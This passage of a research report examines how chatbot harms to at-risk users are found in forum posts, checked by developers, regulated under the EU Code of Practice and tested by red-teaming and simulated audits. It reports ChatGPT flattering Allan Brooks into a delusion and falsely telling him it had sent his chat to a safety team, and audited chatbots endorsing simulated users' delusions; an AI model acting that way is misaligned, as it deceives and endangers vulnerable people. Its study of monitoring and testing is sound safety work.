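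Reading more unflagged posts would make the recall estimate more precise. If about 2% of them are relevant, a sample of 3,000 would estimate that share to within half a percentage point and put recall between roughly 76% and 84%, again taking the 402,500 as exact. Thomas and colleagues considered such a check infeasible for their study, in which the model flagged 3.4% of 118 million posts, and they estimated recall from posts they had already labelled. For a collection of 5.7 million, though, reading 3,000 posts would take perhaps a week or two.

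### Rare, coded and ironic posts

The main ways to find relevant posts are searching for keywords, measuring similarity to example sentences, prompting a language model, and reading by hand. A filter is more likely to miss posts whose wording is unusual or deliberately obscure, and some at-risk users write that way to avoid moderators. The missed posts are therefore unlikely to be a random sample.

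Keyword search works badly when most posts containing the word are about something else. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, collected 492 tweets containing "fenty", which can mean the opioid fentanyl or a make-up brand. Only 6.7% were about opioids. A word list that flags every tweet containing "fenty" catches all the opioid tweets, but 14 out of 15 tweets it flags are irrelevant, which gives an F1 score of 0.13. Four language models that classified each tweet in context scored between 0.82 and 0.97.

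Keyword searches also miss posts that describe something without naming it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts on X protesting OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, in August 2025. Two people read and labeled every post, and Lai compared their labels with what word lists found. The lists found 61% of the posts that appealed to users' rights but only about 10% of those that described a loss of choice. People claiming a right tend to use the word "right", but they can describe losing a choice in many different ways.

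New code words are hard even for language models to recognize. To imitate new code words, Carpenter and colleagues replaced the drug slang in 160 tweets, half of them about opioids, with the names of Pokémon characters. On average, 98% of the tweets the models flagged were about opioids, but the models found only 59% of the opioid tweets. The models could use context, but short posts often have very little. An hour with a forum moderator who knows the current vocabulary would probably help a developer more than a better prompt.

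Some posts go unlabeled because the model's safety rules block them. GPT-4 returned a content restriction error for 987 of the roughly 57,000 tweets containing "lean", another ambiguous drug term. The researchers counted these as unrelated to opioids, which was correct for most. A developer screening posts about self-harm should count such refusals separately and have a person read them, since a safety rule may well block the most serious posts.

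The similarity search in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for sentences with similar meanings. This method probably handles irony poorly. "I love how my chatbot supports every terrible idea I have" would probably score as similar to sincere praise. A language model is more likely to recognise the complaint, especially if the rest of the post makes it plain, and a regular member of the forum is more likely still. None of these studies measured performance on irony separately, so this ranking is a guess.

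Reading all 5.7 million posts by hand isn't feasible, since one person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 24 working years. The language model filtered them for $2,632. Human readers also disagree with each other. In Lai's study, the two readers made the same decision 95% of the time, but mostly because each label was absent from most posts. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.51).

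Hand labels may be most useful for training the filter. Thomas and colleagues labelled 2,000 posts, used most of them to fine-tune a model (train it further on examples), and tested it on 300 others. Recall was 93% both with a prompt alone and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning raised precision from 68% to 88%. The filter in *Move Fast and Mend Things* used only a prompt and had 70% precision, so fine-tuning might improve it by about as much.

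### Turning posts into categories

The model gave each flagged post six labels, recording who suffered the harm, who was using the AI, why the writer posted, how serious the writer seemed to think the harm was, and which kinds of data and which AI capabilities were involved. It then summarised each post in two or three sentences.

The team built its taxonomy from these summaries instead of an existing list of categories. The model first extracted short concepts such as "sycophancy and excessive agreement", on average 4.89 per post. It then merged duplicates in batches of 200, and about 43,000 concepts remained after further rounds of merging. The researchers put the 20,000 most common into a single prompt and had the model arrange them into two levels, with 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Finally, the model reread each full post and assigned every category that it identified with at least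 70% confidence.

Two researchers checked each step. The last column shows how often they agreed before they discussed their differences.

| Step | What they checked | Result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 100 posts | Precision 70%, recall 97% within the sample | 90% |
| Six labels | 94 posts | 86% correct overall, 67% to 100% by label | 82% |
| Summaries | 100 posts | 93% factual, 96% complete | 92% and 93% |
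| Building the taxonomy | 24 categories of an expert taxonomy | 13 covered, 8 partly covered, 3 not covered | 88% |
| Assigning categories | 129 assignments on 60 posts | 89% correct | 72% |

The least reliable label was who was using the AI, which the model got right in 8 of 12 posts. A developer would need this label to tell a woman's account of her own delusion from her husband's account of it. The model scored perfectly on how serious the writer thought the harm was, but that score comes from only eight posts. Seven percent of the summaries described a harm that was not in the original post, which would be about 40,000 summaries across the whole dataset. Anyone acting on a summary should read the original post first.

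The check shows whether the model's assigned categories were right, but not how often the model left out a category that belonged. It also included only about two examples per category, too few to tell whether the model assigns any particular category, such as self-harm, reliably.

All 60 posts had at least one correct category, although about 30% of flagged posts should have been irrelevant. This last step may have removed the irrelevant posts, as the researchers had expected. But the taxonomy has a broad category for user frustration, which holds 45% of all posts, and many irrelevant complaints could pass as correct there.

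Dropping the 23,000 least common concepts is a bigger concern for at-risk users. A new danger to a small group would start as a rare concept, so this step works against the team's stated aim of spotting emerging harms. A developer could keep the rare concepts that mention illness, self-harm or children and have someone read them.

### What the taxonomy covers

To see whether their method had missed well-known risks, the researchers compared their taxonomy with the MIT AI Risk Repository's, which experts compiled from existing research. The Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13 of the MIT taxonomy's 24 categories and partly covered 8. The three it did not cover were the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. The collection contained some posts on these subjects, but too few to form categories. The Reddit taxonomy also included several harms that the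 MIT one lacked, such as unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms and grief over discontinued AI companions.

The comparison shows that Reddit users discuss most of the risks on the experts' list. It covered only names and descriptions, so it can't show whether the posts under a heading contain anything a developer could use. The two lists are also not fully independent. Gemini's training data probably included published risk taxonomies, and it may have arranged the concepts in similar ways.

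The category closest to the concerns of at-risk users is psychological distress, with 82,024 posts. About half of these are classified as general anxiety about AI, such as fear of losing a job. Another 19,100 concern addiction and dependence, 8,477 grief over companions, and 5,393 severe mental-health crises and self-harm. The last group is less than 1% of the dataset.

No subcategory deals with eating disorders. The invented post fits best under failures to follow instructions, which contains 32,427 posts and is defined as causing wasted time and effort. Since a post can have several categories, the model could also have placed it under severe crises, but that definition lists suicidal thoughts, self-harm, delusions and psychosis and doesn't mention eating. A trust and safety team that read only the psychological categories might miss the post.

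### Grief over retired companion models

Posts expressing grief over a lost companion showed the clearest pattern over time. Rowe and colleagues found that they rose sharply in August 2025 and February 2026, the months when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI did not sell the model as a companion, but many people used it as one. The company first removed it on August 7, when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT permanently on February 13. Smaller rises coincided with changes at Character.AI, a companion app, which restricted users under 18 in October 2025 and phased out older models in April and May 2026.

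Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Activity peaked in the same two months as the two large spikes on Reddit and was highest in February. The Reddit spikes are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one forum or of Gemini's labels.

The number of posts is still a poor measure of how many people were grieving. The accounts in Wu's collection posted about ten times each on average, and in Lai's smaller one, from August 2025, ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts. Many people were also protesting for reasons other than grief. Among the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it and 29% mentioned users' rights (a post could give two reasons). A spike like this includes posts from people in distress,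 annoyed customers and campaigners, and a developer would have to read the posts to tell them apart.

Shortly before retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users at about that time, so this could have been hundreds of thousands of people.

The posts also can't establish what had changed. Many users described the newer models as cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, tested that claim and found that empathy had not changed. Someone who loses a familiar model may experience its replacement as cold even if it is equally empathetic. The distress would be just as real, but making the new model warmer might not relieve it.

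### Does detection take days instead of months?

The researchers conclude that their method cuts the time needed to detect harms "from months to days". Their evidence is that the effects of product changes were visible in the data within days. But they analyzed old posts, using a version of Gemini from August 2026, a year after the first wave of grief. They showed that people posted quickly, but not that a team running the method in August 2025 would have noticed quickly, or how many false alarms it would have had to investigate first.

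The categories also reflect hindsight, because the final taxonomy was based on all 18 months of posts, including those from February 2026. A taxonomy built in August 2025 might have had no category for grief over companions, and those posts could have been scattered among complaints about updates and lost features. A fair test would build the taxonomy from posts up to a certain date, apply it to later posts week by week, and record when the first alarm occurred.

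Besides, nobody needed special software to notice this event. OpenAI knew when it had removed the model. Thousands of users protested within hours, Lai reports, and the company reversed its decision within days. The "months" in the comparison are the time taken by incident databases, formal studies and revisions of expert taxonomies, not the time a company needs to read its own users' complaints. Even formal research can be faster. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese- and English-language reactions to the change, came out the same month.

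The method would be more valuable for a harm that isn't tied to a launch date, such as a safeguard that stops working in long conversations or a dependence that builds up over a year. These harms are also the hardest to detect quickly. As Rowe and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can detect a harm this way until the people affected post about it, and someone becoming dependent on a chatbot may take months to see that as a problem.

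The choice of forums also makes it harder to support claims about growth. The team picked forums by their share of harm posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the 18-month period. If two forums are the same size, and the share of harm posts rises from 2% to 10% in one and falls from 10% to 2% in the other, their combined share is 6% at both the start and the end. A researcher who picks the forum with the higher share at the end will keep only the first and report that harm posts have become five times as common.

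Something like this may have inflated the growth the researchers found in the total number of harm posts and in concerns about AI agents acting without permission, which rose steeply in early 2026. It probably matters less for the grief spikes, which lasted weeks and matched known events, although it could distort their relative size. Picking forums by their share of harm posts across the whole period would reduce the problem.

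The paper also does not show that Google's product teams use the method. It suggests that product safety teams "could run" the method regularly on forums about their own products and use the results to decide what to test. The researchers have not yet explored their idea of a tool for presenting the findings to such teams. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since all the computing for the study came to $3,515. Paying staff to read the findings and work out which reports are true would cost more.

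## How a developer checks a report and acts on it

After software flags a post like the one about calorie numbers, someone at the company has to find out whether the failure is real, how dangerous it is and who can fix it. Outsiders rarely see this work, but OpenAI's job advertisements are some of the best evidence of how one company organises it.

### What OpenAI hires people to do

A team in OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations group "provides safety intelligence for OpenAI's products", according to the company's job description *Quantitative Intelligence Analyst*. The analyst looks for weak, early signs of risks that nobody measures yet and turns them into something the company can track. With the calorie post, the analyst might turn one woman's complaint into a weekly count of replies that go against a user's standing request.

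A second advertisement, for OpenAI's *Technical Intelligence Analyst*, is for someone who builds tools to identify, validate and prioritise risks, including rare patterns. The role closest to at-risk users is OpenAI's *Strategic Risk Analyst, Behavioral & Psychological Risk*. OpenAI wanted someone with at least five years' experience assessing risks such as violence, self-harm or addiction. The analyst would develop severity models and escalation pathways, contribute to reviews after incidents, and assess whether safeguards work. The wider group was building a "radar" to combine the company's internal signals with outside intelligence and real-world events. The advertisement has closed, and OpenAI may have filled the position or dropped it.

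None of these advertisements mentions online forums, so the outside intelligence might include community reports or only news stories and tips from other organisations. The group also describes its purpose largely as reducing "abuse", which usually means people misusing a product. The writer of the invented post did not misuse the chatbot, so staff used to looking for misuse could overlook her, or mistake her instruction about calorie numbers for an attempt to manipulate the chatbot.

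These job descriptions describe the work a company intends to do, but not how many reports staff check, how long a check takes or how often it changes a product. The Pulitzer Center describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with ChatGPT's messages, which suggests that OpenAI's capacity falls short of its plans, although that group may not be the one in the advertisements.

The public also hears about this work partly through people whose job is to present it well. OpenAI wants its *Strategic Narrative and Impact Lead, Intelligence and Investigations* to be able to tell "credible evidence from an interesting anecdote" and to turn the group's work into compelling stories for the public and governments. A Santa Clara University page about chatbot psychosis quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well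 on them.

All of this concerns one company, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and the makers of companion apps may divide the work differently. At a small companion-app company, the person who answers support emails may have to do all the work.

### One report, from forum to fix

The steps below illustrate how a developer might apply the kinds of tasks in OpenAI's advertisements to the invented post about calorie numbers. They are not any company's documented procedure.

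| Step | What staff do | What ends or pauses the work |
|---|---|---|
| Remove identifying details | Rewrite the post as a short description of the failure | The description would still identify the writer, so staff discard it |
| Judge severity and urgency | Ask how bad the harm could be, for whom, and how soon | The behaviour is annoying but harmless, so the post goes to ordinary product feedback |
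| Look for independent reports | Search other forums and direct complaints | Every report traces back to a source that staff know to be fabricated |
| Identify the model and version | Compare the date of the failure with release records | The chatbot belongs to another company, which should get the report |
| Reproduce the behaviour | Run synthetic conversations on the old and new versions | Enough varied attempts produce no failure, so the work pauses until staff have checked the logs |
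| Check usage logs in aggregate | Have software count similar failures | The logs show nothing either, so staff file the report as unconfirmed and set a date to look again |
| Assign an owner | Name one person who can change the product | Nobody accepts it, and the report dies without anyone having decided that it should |
| Fix | Change the model, the settings or the surrounding software | The owner decides that a fix would do more harm than good and records why |
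| Retest | Repeat the tests and look for side effects | The failure persists, so the report goes back to the owner |
| Tell users | Publish what went wrong and what changed | Staff close the report |

The rewritten post might say only that a user in recovery from an eating disorder asked a chatbot never to give calorie totals, that it complied for months, and that it then gave them twice in one evening, possibly after an update. Staff need the approximate date to identify the version, but not her username, the name of the forum or how long she has been in recovery.

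Staff would rate the severity as high, because calorie totals could contribute to a relapse. The report may also be urgent, because the failure may have started with an update and may still be exposing more people each day. If the harm could be grave, the company may want to reverse the update before it finishes checking. If a post suggests that its writer is in immediate danger, it shouldn't wait in a queue, because a forum moderator might be able to reach the person that night.

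Suppose staff then find six similar posts. Two repeat the original and one concerns a different chatbot, which leaves three that seem independent. The author of one of these says the numbers reappeared only when the chatbot laid out the meals as a table. That detail is more useful than the number of posts, because staff can use it to decide what to test.

According to the release records, an update went out two days before the post. Companies often release updates to some users first, so the person who wrote the post may not have had this one yet, and staff should test both versions. The staff then write conversations in which a simulated user mentions an eating disorder, asks the chatbot not to give calorie numbers, talks about other things and later requests a table of dinners. This avoids exposing anyone with an eating disorder to the failure and keeps the post's wording out of the company's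 test collection.

Totals appeared in 4 of 300 conversations with the old version (1.3%) and 31 of 300 with the new one (10.3%). The gap is too large to be chance, so the writer was probably right about the update. But the old version also failed sometimes, so going back to it would not fully solve the problem.

A developer can check usage logs to see whether the same failure is happening to real users. Software counts the conversations in which someone asked the chatbot not to give calorie numbers and it gave them anyway, and staff see only the totals for each version. The count will be too low because it misses people who worded the request unusually or made it months ago in another conversation, but it may still show whether the failure affects dozens of people or thousands.

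Deciding which team should fix a fault can be harder than finding it. The team that trained the model and the team behind the memory feature, which stores users' preferences, might each blame the other's work. If the update had shortened the chatbot's stored summaries of earlier conversations and the instruction about calories had dropped out, the memory team would be responsible. It could restore the longer summaries at once and later build a setting for such requests, so that they no longer depend on a summary.

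Retesting should include new conversations as well as the ones staff used to design the fix, because a fix may work on those and fail on others. It should also cover users whom the fix might hurt. Someone with diabetes may need precise nutritional figures, and a person who mentions an eating disorder should still be able to get help with dinner. Adding the new tests to the standard set lets staff notice if a later update brings the failure back.

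A release note could say that the chatbot sometimes gave calorie numbers after users had asked it to leave them out, and that the company has fixed this. A message to each affected account would reach more of these users, but it would also reveal that the company had inferred something about their health. The release note seems better, even though the writer of the post may never see it.

### False leads

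Anyone can fake a screenshot of a chat by first changing the text on the web page. A genuine screenshot can also mislead, because it may show a cruel reply but not the earlier message in which the user asked the chatbot to play a cruel character. A full conversation that the user chooses to share, including any personal settings, would settle most of these doubts.

Posts leave out context about people as well as about chats. Even psychiatrists can find it hard to tell how a chatbot affected someone. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists who report a case of new-onset psychosis in someone who used a chatbot, write that it remains unclear how many such cases are new illness and how many are existing illness getting worse. A developer reading a forum post knows far less than a psychiatrist who has examined the patient, so it can often establish what the chatbot did but seldom how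 the person was affected.

Chatbots write some posts. A rival company might generate complaints, or someone might invent a story for attention. But people in these communities use chatbots every day, and someone who is exhausted or unsure of their English may well ask one for help with writing. Signs of AI writing are therefore a reason for staff to look for details they can check rather than discard the post.

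In a coordinated campaign, a few accounts can write a large share of the posts, as in the protests over GPT-4o, but the campaigners can still be right about what a chatbot does. Staff could treat the campaign as a single report and test its claim like any other.

News coverage also produces waves of similar posts. After a widely read story about a chatbot and a delusion, some people will borrow its wording, and others will recognise for the first time what happened to them months earlier. Posts from the two groups may look identical. A post that predates the story, or that includes a correct detail that wasn't in the story, is better evidence of an independent failure. A rise in posts after the story isn't evidence that failures have become more common.

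Testing a report with a few hundred synthetic conversations takes little effort compared with the harm of missing a dangerous failure, so a company can reasonably test many reports that turn out to be false. It needs much stronger evidence before it changes a model that more than a billion people use.

### Why failing to reproduce a report proves little

Chatbots can give different answers to the same message. If a failure occurs in 1% of conversations, a tester who runs 150 of them has a 22% chance of never seeing it (0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). The tester would need about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet if 100,000 people had such a conversation each week, the failure would affect about 1,000 of them.

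Repeating a test won't reproduce a failure if the test lacks the conditions that trigger it. A safeguard may hold for 20 messages and fail after 2,000. The failure may also depend on what the chatbot has stored about the user, the user's settings, or a version of the chatbot that the company has since replaced. OpenAI has acknowledged that safety features can degrade in longer chats, according to Fortune's report on Adler's research, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025). The conversation Adler studied ran to more than a million words over 300 hours, far longer than any ordinary set of test conversations.

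Resending the user's messages to the chatbot doesn't solve the problem either. Once its first answer differs from the original, the user's second message no longer fits, and the new conversation diverges further. Testers can do better by giving the model the original conversation up to a chosen point and generating the next reply many times. They need the transcript, the stored memories and the right model version to do this, and a forum post contains none of them.

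A test that does not reproduce a reported failure therefore shows only that the failure is absent or rare under the conditions tested. To show that a report is false, staff would need a record of the conversation, which they could not find from an anonymous post without first identifying its author.

### What happened when Allan Brooks complained

Allan Brooks, who runs a small business in Canada, had the million-word conversation. He wrote to OpenAI and offered the transcripts, so the company didn't need to reproduce the conversation.

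In May 2025, soon after OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next few weeks, it persuaded him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He is now suing OpenAI, and the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) states that he had no history of mental illness and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which said the chance that it was true was close to zero. The complaint contains allegations, not findings, although Adler's analysis of the chats supports parts of it.

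Brooks first tried to report the problem through ChatGPT itself. It told him that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI's trust and safety team and that people would review it as a serious incident. This was false, because ChatGPT had no way to send it. Although Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, he found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. The false assurance was itself harmful, because a user who believes that staff are already reviewing a conversation has little reason to look for a real way to reach them. Anyone checking screenshots should also know that a genuine image of ChatGPT saying it has filed a report is not evidence that it did.

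Brooks also emailed OpenAI's support staff. He described the psychological effect on him and wrote that others might not be as lucky. The company now had almost everything that a community report lacks, including a known user, the exact words, the dates and an offer to share the full record. According to the complaint, he received automated replies and had to send several emails before a person answered. That person acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

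Nolan reports that Adler found the replies mostly generic or misdirected. Support staff gave advice on personalisation settings and did not pass the case to trust and safety. This would fit with the agent's admission if the agent understood the problem but had no effective way to pass it on, though neither account establishes this. In terms of the earlier sequence, someone may have judged the severity correctly, but no one appears to have taken responsibility for the case.

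Adler also ran OpenAI's own classifiers (programs that label text automatically) on one of Brooks's conversations. They flagged 83% of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages in it for over-validating him, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for affirming that he was unique. Adler told Fortune that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

These percentages come from a single conversation that Adler already knew had gone badly wrong, and the rates differed in other conversations. They don't show how often the same classifiers flag ordinary encouragement. If the classifiers also flagged half of all friendly conversations, OpenAI could hardly have interrupted every one. This problem matters much less once a user has complained. With Brooks's permission, staff could have run the classifiers on his conversations and learned within minutes that his email deserved attention.

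The complaint goes too far in treating a later exchange as an indication that OpenAI was aware of his situation. In that exchange, ChatGPT listed signs of his distress, such as skipped meals and calls to security agencies, but a company's staff don't necessarily know what is on its servers. If nobody read the conversation, the more serious criticism is that OpenAI had the evidence but no working way to notice it, even after he wrote in.

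OpenAI told Fortune that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. In the statement Fortune quotes, OpenAI does not address the support emails. A better model would make cases like this rarer, but it wouldn't help people whose complaints are answered with advice about personalisation settings.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks of developers

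In Europe, checking such reports is becoming partly regulated. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part on severe risks from the most advanced models.

Measure 3.5 of the Code commits signatories to post-market monitoring and lists 11 example methods. One is to monitor software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media "for patterns of use". Signatories must take the list into account but need not use every method. The phrase "patterns of use" fits misuse better than it fits a user's account of being harmed. Several other listed methods would suit at-risk users better, including anonymous reporting channels and frequent dialogue with the people affected. Measure 3.1 adds community consultations and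 interviews on how models affect people, including vulnerable groups.

The wording on serious incidents is firmer. Under Measure 9.1, signatories will review other sources, such as social media posts, media reports and incident databases. If they find, or have good reason to suspect, that their model led to someone's death, they have 10 days to send a first report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. They have 15 days for serious harm to a person's physical or mental health. They must also investigate the root cause, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed.

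The 15-day deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. In a case like Brooks's, if a support agent reads a credible account of serious harm and doesn't pass it on, the company may later disagree with regulators about when it became aware. The rule works only if support staff pass these accounts to the people who have to meet the deadline.

#### The Code's limits

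Signing the Code is voluntary. In February 2026 it had 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and find another way to show that they do. The European Commission says it will concentrate on whether signatories adhere to the Code.

The safety chapter also covers few companies. The experts who led its drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. The chapter covers models, not the products that other companies build with them. OpenAI has to monitor its model inside ChatGPT because it runs both, but a small companion app that uses someone else's model has no such duty under this chapter.

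Most of the chapter concerns systemic risk, which its drafters tie to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Harmful manipulation is probably the systemic risk closest to what happened to Brooks. Signatories discussed it at a 2026 meeting, which the digital-policy project CADE summarised in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The calorie post fits the idea of systemic risk less well, since a much weaker model could make the same mistake. A company could follow the Code closely and still never look for such posts. But if the failure contributed to someone's hospitalisation, the rules on serious incidents might apply to that one case.

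#### Guidance and enforcement since July 2026

On July 17, 2026, the AI Office told signatories how analysing a model's use after release can support post-market monitoring. This can complement tests before release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The summary covers how people use models and how the models behave in practice, but it doesn't mention forums. A company could probably follow this advice with usage logs alone.

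Later guidance can help with finding an owner. Under Measure 8.1 of the Code, the executives who run research or products also own the risks these create, while a separate executive, who must not run either, monitors how the company manages those risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) identifies this measure as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification and offers a detailed checklist. Naming a responsible executive doesn't guarantee that a complaint reaches the right team, but it gives an investigator someone to ask.

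The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2. The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and has launched a complaint tool. If ordinary users can submit complaints through the tool, someone in Brooks's position could report a problem without depending on a company's support staff.

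At-risk users have not been the main focus of EU oversight so far. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response. It reports this alongside concern about AI agents that had broken into computer systems. It also says that an official advisory forum had discussed AI companions as a possible subject for its future work, and it describes an open letter about the most demanding obligations. The signatories complain that these obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

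Verification would have to cover a company's small decisions as well as its published results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'*, argues that companies choose what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. A company investigating the calorie post could classify the failure as a minor fault in following instructions, or stop after 20 short test conversations. Either choice would end the investigation, and the woman who wrote the post would have no way of knowing that the company had looked into it.

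## Why red-teaming and communities find different failures

A developer can miss a failure before release because it is rare, or because no tester tried the situation that causes it. Running more tests helps catch rare failures. But a million test conversations would not reveal that a chatbot stops following a request to leave out calorie numbers if no tester made that request. The users of a popular chatbot have far more conversations than any test team, in situations nobody planned. The drawback is that some users must experience a failure before anyone can post about it.

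### How likely a test is to find a rare failure

If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that it occurs in none of them.

If a hypothetical failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, 10,000 random tests have about a 9.5% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would require about 300,000 tests. For any rare failure, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3/p, where p is the probability that the failure occurs in a given conversation.

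After release, the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, and the failure occurs in about 1,000 of them. If one case in 1,000 leads to a post, about one post appears each day. There is a 95% chance that someone posts within three days, and by then the failure has occurred about 3,000 times.

That figure of 3,000 depends on how often people post, not on how rare the failure is. If the failure were ten times as rare, it would take a month to reach the same 95% chance, but about 3,000 cases would still occur by then. A companion app with only 100,000 conversations a day would have one case of the original failure a day and about one post every 1,000 days, so its developer could hardly rely on forums to find it.

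Someone also has to notice the post, and the Reddit collection that Rowe and colleagues searched averaged about 10,500 posts a day. Users probably almost never post about failures they welcome or don't recognise.

Red-teamers improve their odds of finding a failure by choosing what to test. In the invented investigation of the calorie post, staff knew what to try, and 31 of 300 conversations failed. At that rate, 28 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing the failure. In ordinary traffic, the failure might occur only once in 100,000 conversations, because few people ask a chatbot to leave out calorie numbers. Random testing would then need about 300,000 conversations for the same chance. Testers who never think of the situation have effectively no chance of finding the failure, however many tests they run.

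Red-teamers can also find failures that forums are unlikely to reveal, such as a chatbot helping someone hide an illness from their family, because a user who wanted that help has no reason to complain about it.

### Forecasting from a small test

Most tests record only whether a model failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also measured how close it came to failing. For each request, they estimated the probability that the model's answer would show a particular unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. A model that refuses a request almost every time might still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying. The researchers could detect this without collecting a million answers, because they could calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer from the model itself.

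They then studied how the riskiest request's elicitation probability rises as the number of requests grows. If that probability is 10⁻ᵏ, they assume that k shrinks by about the same factor with every tenfold increase in requests. In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

| Number of requests | k for the riskiest request | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
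|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failure, but could still predict failures at a larger scale.

The researchers tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A forecast of low risk could therefore be badly wrong.

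The method also requires someone to choose the behaviour in advance, so a forecast from tests about chemicals would not have predicted the calorie failure. It assumes that the test requests resemble those of real users. Jones and colleagues note that beta-test data can partly correct a mismatch, but not one that develops later as people change how they use the product.

A community report could supply the missing situation. Staff could then write 1,000 variations on the calorie conversation and use them to forecast how the worst of 100,000 such conversations would turn out. This might not work well, because the experiments on dangerous substances used single requests, while the calorie failure depends on an instruction from months earlier.

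### What a ten-turn simulation can and cannot show

A short test leaves out the months of use that led up to the calorie failure and the failure's effect on the writer. A person's state can also change between conversations. Someone entering a manic episode might ask about a business plan on Monday and again on Friday, after three nights without sleep. An encouraging answer that might be harmless on Monday could be dangerous by Friday, and a test of one conversation wouldn't show this change in risk.

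SIM-VAIL, an automated audit, brings some of this into testing. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit and is a preprint of the study later published as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. The audit combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, which gave 30 simulated users. Each wanted the chatbot to confirm a belief, permit a risky action, give reassurance, offer emotional closeness, play down their symptoms or glorify them.

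Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. Each user had three conversations with each of nine models, for a total of 810 conversations of at most ten turns each. The instructions barred simulated users from asking for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime, so a chatbot could not pass just by refusing an obviously forbidden request. Automated judges scored individual turns and whole conversations from 1 to 10 on 13 measures of mental-health risk.

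Concerning behaviour was most severe with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and least severe with those who had OCD. It was worse when users wanted closeness or glorification than when they wanted reassurance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour and xAI's Grok 4 the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones, except among the Grok models. The average score rose during conversations, most steeply with mania and psychosis, although some chatbots improved after a bad start.

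The study's published *Peer Review File* reports that in 518 of the 810 conversations, the chatbot gave a reply that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour and had at least one more turn in which to recover or get worse. Only two of these conversations involved Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other 516 were 72% of the 720 conversations with the other eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored the individual turns, and models tend to judge their own replies leniently. But in a separate check its leniency averaged only 0.21 points, far too little to explain the gap between it and the other models.

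The 72% is not an estimate of how often such behaviour occurs in normal use, because the simulated users kept pushing for a bad response. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, also warns against reading the results that way. The nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

SIM-VAIL gives as an example the same kind of reassurance loop that Reddit users described, yet OCD and reassurance-seeking received its lowest scores for concerning behaviour. One possible explanation is that each reassuring reply is mild and the harm comes from seeking reassurance many more times than a ten-turn conversation allows. Testers have the advantage with psychosis and mania, because they can see within minutes that a chatbot has endorsed a delusion.

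#### How realistic the simulation is

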